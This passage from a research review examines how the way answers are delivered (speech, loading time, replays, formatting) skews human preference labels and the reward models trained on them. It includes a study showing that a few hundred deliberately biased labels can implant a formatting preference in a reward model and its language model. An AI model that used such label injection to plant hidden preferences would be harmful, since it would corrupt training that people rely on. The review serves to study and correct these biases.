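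Cho and colleagues did not test how well a reward model trained on readers' choices predicts listeners' choices, and no second group judged the 20,000 pairs by reading them. Their results show that training on listeners' labels helps, but they don't show that readers' labels would have helped less. The pairs included answers from GPT-4 and answers written to suit speech. Readers might also have preferred many of these to the small models' usual output, so their labels could have produced some of the same improvement.

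The researchers also gave the raters different instructions from those in an ordinary text study, telling them to imagine a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa and giving them a list of criteria to consider. The raters' choices may reflect these instructions as well as the experience of listening. Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) add in *Ready to Speak* that the labels mix helpfulness with suitability for speech, so nobody can tell from a vote which quality decided it.

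To fill the gap, researchers would need to have a new group read the same 20,000 pairs, with the same instructions about a voice assistant, and train a second Falcon or OLMo on that group's choices. If listeners then preferred the model trained on listeners' choices, the cause would be that its labelers had heard the answers.

One result suggests that separate training for speech may matter less for a capable model. GPT-4 had no training on SpeechPref, but when it was given the instructions and examples, its answers won or tied 88.3% of comparisons with its ordinary ones and beat those of the best Falcon version by 10 points. GPT-4 is a much larger model, so the comparison with Falcon doesn't isolate the value of listeners' labels. Even with the instructions, 13.6% of GPT-4's answers contained lists or symbols that speech software can't read properly, compared with 1.2% of Falcon's.

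### Learning speech rules from text

A reward model that receives only text can learn which answers suit speech if its training labels reflect that preference. Thonet and colleagues built pairs of answers for two settings, a coffee-shop assistant and cooking recipes. In each pair, the preferred version was easy for speech software to read aloud, and the rejected one contained abbreviations, symbols, web addresses or compact numbers. After training on 100 pairs, a conventional reward model picked the preferred version in more than 99% of new pairs. With only 10 training pairs, it picked correctly 87% of the time for the coffee shop and 95% for recipes.

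These pairs were far easier than real ones, because the researchers had designed one answer to be better instead of asking listeners to choose. But the result means that, for features as visible in the text as a web address, the main obstacle is the lack of suitable labels rather than the lack of audio input. This may not apply to subtler differences between listeners' and readers' judgments, most of which have no known cause in the text.

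High accuracy also did not guarantee good results in training. Thonet and colleagues compared training a language model on the conventional reward model with training it on a simpler score built from 40 named features, such as spelled-out numbers and conversational phrasing. Training on the simpler score produced answers that were better suited to speech and at least as helpful, even though that score was sometimes less accurate at predicting the preferred version. A two-by-two test should therefore measure accuracy and also have readers and listeners compare the answers that language models produce after training on each reward model.

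### How few biased labels it takes

A reward model may pick up bias from an interface that affects only a small share of the labels. *From Lists to Emojis* measured how a slight bias in labels passes into a reward model and then into a language model trained with it.

The study first measured formatting preferences in people and in reward models. In about 50,000 votes from Arena, 38.8% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. The researchers then had several AI judges compare two versions of an answer, one with a certain feature and one without it. One Bradley–Terry reward model, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, preferred the version with bold text 95.5% of the time and the version with a list 68.5% of the time, but the version with emoji only 15% of the time.

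A reward model gives each text a fixed score, so it can score the bold version higher almost every time even if the difference is tiny. A person choosing between nearly identical answers won't always pick the same one. The 95.5% therefore doesn't mean that bold affects the reward model far more than it affects people.

In the main experiment, the researchers took UltraFeedback, a set of preference labels made by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which either answer contained one of the formatting features. This left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which an answer with bold text or a list was marked as better than one without it, and trained a new reward model on each mixture. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version in 200 test cases.

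| Biased pairs added | Preferred bold | Preferred list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each reward model in the table had at most one kind of bias added. We calculate that 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. The smaller number was enough to create a marked preference for lists.

So few labels had so much influence partly because the researchers had removed all other evidence about formatting, leaving nothing in the remaining 71,600 pairs to contradict the idea that lists are good. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other labels would involve lists, and 100 biased ones would probably have much less effect. The experiment is therefore most relevant to features that are rare in the training data. For example, if nearly all the labels for answers with equations came from one page that failed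 to render them, a reward model could learn to dislike equations from a few hundred labels.

The biased reward models also affected language models' output. When a reward model biased toward both bold and lists was used to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, probably because the candidates also differed in content. The reward model without added bias also favored formatting, though generally less.

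Training with DPO increased the formatting further. The increase was largest when the researchers trained in three rounds, with the language model writing new answers in each round and the biased reward model labeling them. After the first round, which used a third of the prompts, the formatting bias was about as strong as after ordinary DPO on all the prompts, and it kept growing in the later rounds.

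The researchers made the biased pairs themselves, so the study doesn't show that any interface produces such a bias. It supports only the later steps, in which biased labels produce a biased reward model and that reward model changes the language model.

### Model rankings in different settings

Voting sites built for different uses often rank the same language models differently. This is weaker evidence about reward models because the sites rank the language models people voted on, not reward models trained on those votes, and because the users and their questions usually differ between sites along with the interface.

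*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes inside a code editor. When a programmer paused, the tool showed two suggested continuations, one above the other, and the programmer accepted one with a keystroke or kept typing. The tool waited until both suggestions were ready, so a faster model gained no advantage. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

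The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and at 0.48 with its general ranking. Because the comparison covers at most ten models, even the 0.62 is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to very close agreement. The earlier comparison of votes on runnable code with Chatbot Arena's coding votes gave a similar correlation, 0.68, and has the same weakness.

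Chi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the tasks and data. Every request in the editor came with existing code, and most were for code to insert in the middle of it. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions included code, and 2.6% were requests for an insertion.

The votes within the editor show how much the task can matter when the interface stays the same. When the researchers compared the models' win rates on website and server work with those on algorithm problems, 28 of 90 differed by more than 16.6 points. Only 6 differed by that much between Python and other programming languages. Some of these differences must be noise, because each comparison uses only part of the votes. But the contrast suggests that a change of task alone could explain much of the disagreement with Chatbot Arena.

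*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It studies a separate tab of the same name on the Chatbot Arena site, for models that can search the web. Like the general tab, it showed two anonymous answers side by side. Its visitors asked for current facts and help with decisions more often than visitors to the general tab, and asked about programming and creative writing less often. The researchers put a model without search in the search tab and a model with search in the general tab.

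The ordinary model did worse than the searching models in the search tab, as expected when people want current information. In general chat, the searching model did about as well as the ordinary one overall. It did better on requests for facts, and there was weak evidence that it did slightly worse on tasks such as editing text. Its strengths therefore mostly carried over to different questions and expectations on the same site. We can learn little from this about the effect of interfaces, because both tabs displayed answers in much the same way.

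How much people favored longer answers also depended on the kind of question. The Bradley–Terry coefficient for length was 0.334 across all Search Arena votes but 0.156 for simple factual questions, with no change of screen or device. If a developer found that voice users favored longer answers less than chat users did, part of the reason might be that people ask voice assistants factual questions more often. A developer can rule out this explanation by having people read and hear answers to the same prompts, as Broukhim and colleagues did.

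Zhuo and colleagues found more agreement within their site for runnable code, where two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o1-mini, formed a clear top tier across programming languages and execution environments. So large differences between models can persist across some changes of setting, but a reward model often has to distinguish between answers that are much closer in quality.

### The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

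In April 2025, Meta publicized the high Arena ranking of an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released for download was a different model and ranked far lower when Arena tested it. People often cite the episode as an example of a model trained to please Arena's voters. The experimental version's ranking fell after the adjustment for style and tone, which gives this interpretation some support.

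The two versions ranked differently on the same site, so the difference came from the models rather than the interface. The episode suggests that a developer can gain votes by tuning a model to the tastes of one group of voters. It doesn't show whether the experimental version would have lost its advantage on a phone, in a code editor or through a speaker. Testing that would require people to compare the same two versions in one of those settings.

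## Recording, randomizing and modeling the interface

A developer who knows that delivery affects votes can deliver every answer the same way, randomize the delivery, correct for it afterwards with a regression, or give it to the reward model as an input. All four methods can handle a bonus or penalty that is the same for every answer. Interactions between delivery and an answer's features are harder to handle, because when raters give length less weight in speech than on a page, no single ranking is right for both.

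### Delivering every answer in the same way

The simplest way to keep an answer from winning votes because it arrived first is to show neither answer until both are ready. The voting sites for code suggestions and for runnable programs both do this. It removes any head start, but a long shared wait can still affect which answer wins, so Zhuo and colleagues go too far when they write that preferences are then "based solely on the quality and behavior of the generated programs".

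Chi and colleagues found that the longer programmers waited for the slower of two suggestions, the less likely they were to accept either one, which reduced the number of votes. The researchers responded by showing fast pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. A Bradley–Terry ranking can handle unequal numbers of comparisons, but a reward model trained on these votes would learn less about the slower models' answers.

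In a chat the wait would be much longer. Chen and colleagues report that the median visitor to compar:IA waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers to finish. Visitors can read while the text arrives, but under this rule they would see an empty page and then two blocks of text at once. Releasing both answers at the same readable pace would avoid the blocks, but someone would have to check the pace in the visitor's browser, since compar:IA's developers mistakenly thought their replays took three seconds.

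Even perfectly matched delivery produces labels for only one interface, so it doesn't help with interactions.

### Letting chance decide the delivery

Randomly assigning how answers are delivered breaks the link between source and delivery that makes confounding so damaging. It also lets researchers measure how much delivery matters, which they can't do when delivery is fixed. The replay draw in compar:IA is a good model for a deliberate experiment, except for its record-keeping. The public data omit the draws, and when Chen and colleagues reconstructed them from the logs, they found no earlier fresh answer for 509 of the 8,604 replays. Saving each draw's result and probability would have avoided this problem.

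The number of votes needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in win rates between two conditions, at the usual 5% significance level. When the win rates are near 50%, the standard formula is:

```
votes per condition ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / (difference)²
```

| Difference in win rate | Votes per condition |
|---|---|
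| 26 points | 60 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |

A busy site could therefore detect a penalty as large as the one for replays in an afternoon, while a 2-point effect would take far more votes. The formula also assumes independent votes and equal groups, so real studies need more votes than it gives. The 1,005 votes in the replay analysis gave a standard error of 4.4 points. At that rate, a study would need about 6,100 votes to detect a 5-point effect, roughly twice the formula's 3,140. Only about 22% of the comparable conversations on compar:IA ended in a decisive vote, so collecting 3,140 votes would take about 14,000 conversations.

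Detecting interactions takes even more votes. To test whether a penalty is 5 points larger for long answers than for short ones, a developer would need 3,140 votes in each of four groups, or about 12,600 in all. This is a practical obstacle because interactions are the effects most likely to make a reward model rank answers incorrectly.

Randomization also deliberately gives some users a worse experience. A site can't randomly assign devices to its visitors, although a company can tell paid raters which device to use. If nobody records which interface each rating came from, the reward model learns an average over a mixture of interfaces that may not match any real product.

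### Correcting for loading time on SEAL Showdown

A site that has neither fixed nor randomized how answers are delivered can try to correct for the effects of delivery afterwards. The clearest example is SEAL Showdown, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). People use an ordinary chat application with the model of their choice. Occasionally the application offers them a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, it streams an answer from their current model beside one from another model, with both names hidden. They choose the one they prefer, or mark both as good or both as bad, and the conversation continues from the winner.

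Scale AI ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry formula that has three additional terms:

```
P(A preferred to B) = σ(strength_A − strength_B
                        + γ₁ × extra tokens
                        + γ₂ × extra Markdown elements
                        + γ₃ × extra loading time)
```

Other terms account for a general preference for one side and for the advantage of being the model already in use. Each γ is estimated from the votes, as in Arena's style control.

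Voters favored longer answers, more formatting and longer loading times. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of comparisons, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI suggests that people may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but adds that a factor missing from the regression could explain the association.

The controls changed the ranking considerably. Models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

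| Model | No controls | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini ranked low in Scale AI's comparison partly because they often returned plain text. Scale AI didn't ask models for Markdown and displayed their answers as received, so plain-text answers appeared beside others with headers and bold type. Controlling for Markdown moved o3 from 9th to 5th and raised o4-mini's score, though not its rank. Instructing the models to use Markdown might have had the same effect without a statistical adjustment.

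The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th when the ranking controlled for loading time. The control seems to have corrected for an unearned advantage, but it may also have removed a real one, because thinking may improve the answer as well as lengthen the wait. In direct comparisons, thinking versions of Claude models won more often than ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though not consistently on easier ones.

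An invented example shows how the control can go wrong. An ordinary model and a thinking model each take 10 seconds on easy questions and give equally good answers. On hard questions, the ordinary model still takes 10 seconds, while the thinking model takes 40 and gives answers that are better by 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Voters don't care about the wait.

| Half of the questions | Extra wait for the thinking model | True gap in quality |
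|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 seconds | 0 |
| Hard | 30 seconds | 1.0 |

The thinking model wins 61.6% of the votes, and without a control for loading time, its score is 0.47 higher than the other model's. With loading time in the regression, the best fit gives the two models equal strength and adds 0.033 to the score for each second of waiting. This fits the data perfectly but wrongly attributes the thinking model's entire real advantage to a preference for waiting.

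The wait is a *mediator*, meaning that thinking might affect the vote through it. *Regression and Causality* (2020) advises leaving mediators out of a regression meant to measure a total effect. A ranking of texts is instead meant to measure everything except the effect of the wait, and controlling for a mediator can sometimes achieve that. But *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that the resulting estimate is biased when something else influences both the mediator and the outcome. In the example, the difficulty of the question is such an influence, because it determines both how long the model thinks and how much the thinking helps.

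Length probably accounts for much of the drop to 7th place. Long answers take longer to load and also win more votes, so a regression that controls only for loading time attributes some of the effect of length to the wait. With all three controls, the thinking version ranked 3rd, the same as with length alone. It still scored lower than the ordinary version, 1,067 to 1,094, and nobody can tell from these votes how much of that gap is a penalty for real improvements.

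In compar:IA's congestion results, answers slowed by busy servers gained no detectable advantage, which makes it less likely that users prefer slower answers. If waiting doesn't win votes, the latency control can remove only differences in quality. A correct adjustment would raise the slow models if waiting loses them votes. However, the two sites have different users and models, so Scale AI would need to delay some answers at random to find out how waiting affects its own ranking.

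Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out two conditions for this kind of adjustment that apply to interfaces as well:

- **No unmeasured common causes.** In their example, doctors ask more technical questions and also prefer more technical answers, so a model that doesn't know who is asking confuses the two. Phone users may likewise ask different questions from people at a desk, and want different answers for reasons unrelated to the screen.
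- **Overlap.** Every kind of answer must sometimes appear under every condition. If thinking answers always take more than 30 seconds and ordinary ones never do, the data contain no fast thinking answers, and the regression can only guess how they would have done.

Randomization satisfies both conditions by design. Where it isn't possible, a developer can use just the part of the wait unrelated to the text, as Chen and colleagues did with congestion. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes a proposal to use instrumental variables in a similar way when training on preferences.

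### Giving the interface to the reward model

A regression of this kind produces one corrected ranking. A reward model that receives the interface condition can produce a different ranking for each interface. It scores the prompt *x*, the answer *y* and a description of the condition, *c*:

```
P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A, c_A) − r(x, B, c_B) )
```

The description could be a line of text such as "heard through a speaker" or "appeared all at once". In training, it records how the rater received each answer. When developers use the reward model to train a voice assistant, they set *c* to speech for every answer. A penalty that all spoken answers share then cancels out, but the model can still score a long answer lower for listeners than for readers.

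No published reward model appears to take latency, rendering or device as an input, but researchers have tested other kinds of context. For their 2024 paper *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built pairs of answers in which the better one depends entirely on the context. In one pair, both answers argue that pineapple belongs on pizza. One stresses nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class, and the other stresses economics, which suits a student preparing for a business competition.

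Without the context, a reward model can do no better than chance, and theirs was right 51% of the time. Adding a description of the situation raised this to 75%, and training on such examples raised it to 96%. So the design can work when the training data contain clear reversals. However, GPT-4 wrote these examples and their labels to make the right choice obvious, and the differences between listeners and readers are much less clear.

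The same researchers also found that reward models can fail to follow instructions. They added an instruction to give *bad* answers higher scores, which should have reversed the models' choices. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, the ordinary reward model still gave the higher score to the answer people had originally preferred 65% of the time. The specially trained model did so 52% of the time, which is better but far from a reversal.

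Too much context can also make models less accurate. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a simulated user's profile and asked which of two answers that user would prefer. With the full profile, about 200 statements of values and four of style, the best models were right less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. That second figure is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly with the relevant statements. The gap still suggests that a short description of the interface is safer than a long list of metadata.

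A developer with few labels from a new interface might supply example choices instead of a description. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a user's profile from 32 choices. The inferred profile raised their reward model's average accuracy from 53% to 76%, while the true profile raised it to 80%. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describe reward models that adapt directly to a few example preferences. A few dozen listeners' choices might adapt such a model to speech, although one listener's choices are noisy and the examples would have to reveal a pattern that holds across prompts. *UXBench Pro* (2026) uses a more conventional method, scoring each answer with the conversation and a user profile as inputs.

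Conditioning the reward model on how answers were delivered still requires varied data. If one source's answers were always replays, the model can fit their losses equally well by penalizing replays or by penalizing the source's usual wording. Randomizing delivery is the best way to separate the two effects.

Companies already deliver different answers by voice and by text, so a voice assistant's reward model may have to judge answers unlike the text answers that people labeled to train it. For *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the same account of a quarrel that ended with the user falling down some stairs. They collected 30 typed and 30 spoken conversations with each assistant in July 2026.

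| Assistant | Median words, text | Median words, voice | Advised medical care, text | Advised medical care, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 217 | 76 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 404 | 44 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 118 | 113 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Grok | 388 | 42 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

A reward model trained to compare 400-word answers may be unreliable on 44-word ones. Rewarding answers just for being easy to listen to is also risky, because all four assistants, when speaking, were more likely to omit advice that an injured person needs. Brevity can't be the only reason, since GPT gave such advice less often even though its answers stayed about the same length. But the study used a single scenario, and Lee and colleagues collected GPT's answers through an interface designed for tasks rather than ordinary chat, so the word counts are examples, not general averages.

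### What to record with each label

Three of the four remedies depend on records that most preference datasets lack, and even fixed delivery needs checking. Chi and colleagues' tool logged the latency and length of each suggestion, its position, the type of file and an anonymous user ID. It did so even for programmers who kept their code private, so a site can often record the interface without recording more of what people write. For a chat or voice product, a fuller list would be:

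| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| When the request left, and when the first and last words appeared in the browser | Separates a late start from slow writing |
| Whether the text was fresh or stored, and the result and probability of any random draw | Allows a fair comparison of deliveries |
| Whether reasoning was visible, and whether the rater opened it | Identifies material that the reward model may not receive |
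| A saved copy of the page as displayed | Reveals raw symbols, broken tables and programs that failed to run |
| Device, window size and how far the rater scrolled | Shows how much of each answer the rater could have read |
| For speech, the voice, its speed and any repeat plays | Separates a reaction to speech from a reaction to one voice |
| Position or order of the answers | Corrects for a preference for one side or for the later answer |
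| The exact question, the instructions, and whether the rater wrote the prompt | Shows what the rater was judging |
| Time of the vote, and whether both answers had finished | Identifies votes on incomplete answers |
| Ratings as well as the choice, including ties | Allows separate thresholds for listeners, who choose on smaller differences |
| Comparisons that ended without a vote | Shows whether delivery changed who voted |

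compar:IA's public data cover a few of these items, but only for completed answers, so a visitor who gave up on a slow answer leaves no trace. Unfinished comparisons are easy to overlook because they produce no label, but without them nobody can check whether a slow or awkward interface drove away a particular kind of rater.

### Whether delivery should count

Before removing an effect of delivery, a developer has to decide whether it is an error. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that such decisions depend on why developers consult raters, and distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

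When raters serve as an *extension* of the developers, they apply the developers' standards to more cases than the developers could judge themselves. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, and preferred raters who agreed with its researchers. If the developers want raters to judge the words, a vote that changes because of a replay is a mistake, and the developers are free to correct it.

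Raters who serve as *evidence* help establish something the developers don't know, such as whether an answer is accurate or whether users like it. A dose of medicine is equally correct whether it is read or heard, so when delivery changes a judgment of accuracy, at least one of the judgments is wrong. If the developers want to learn what users like, the difference between readers and listeners is part of the answer. Coyne makes the related point that agreement between raters is a sensible check on factual judgments but a poor one on preferences, where people may simply differ.

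A representative group acting as an *authority* has the right to decide how a system should behave, even if the developers disagree, so developers have less freedom to adjust its votes. But compar:IA's visitors probably did not mean to rule against stored answers, because the reasons they gave were about content. Raters can decide about delivery only if they know they are being asked about it.

Coyne recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality of an answer, in the way that suits that quality. For a voice assistant, some raters could check facts and safety advice by reading, with time to look things up, while others judged length and tone by listening. Coyne thinks style is mainly for the company to decide, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. The company might still want listeners' opinions, because it can't judge from a transcript how tedious an answer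 is to hear.

Speed needs a separate measure in either case. Training a language model doesn't change how fast the servers run, but it does change how much the model writes and how long it reasons, both of which affect how long people wait. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting follow-up questions alongside votes, because shared delays cancel out in votes. A developer could also subtract an explicit penalty per second from the training score. The team could change this penalty when its servers got faster, which it couldn't do with a dislike of long answers hidden in old votes.

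Separate judgments of each quality still have to be combined. Coyne doesn't offer a formula for weighing one quality against another, but points out that a single overall vote also weighs them, without anyone choosing the weights. With separate judgments, the team behind a voice assistant would have to decide openly how many extra seconds of listening a piece of medical advice is worth.
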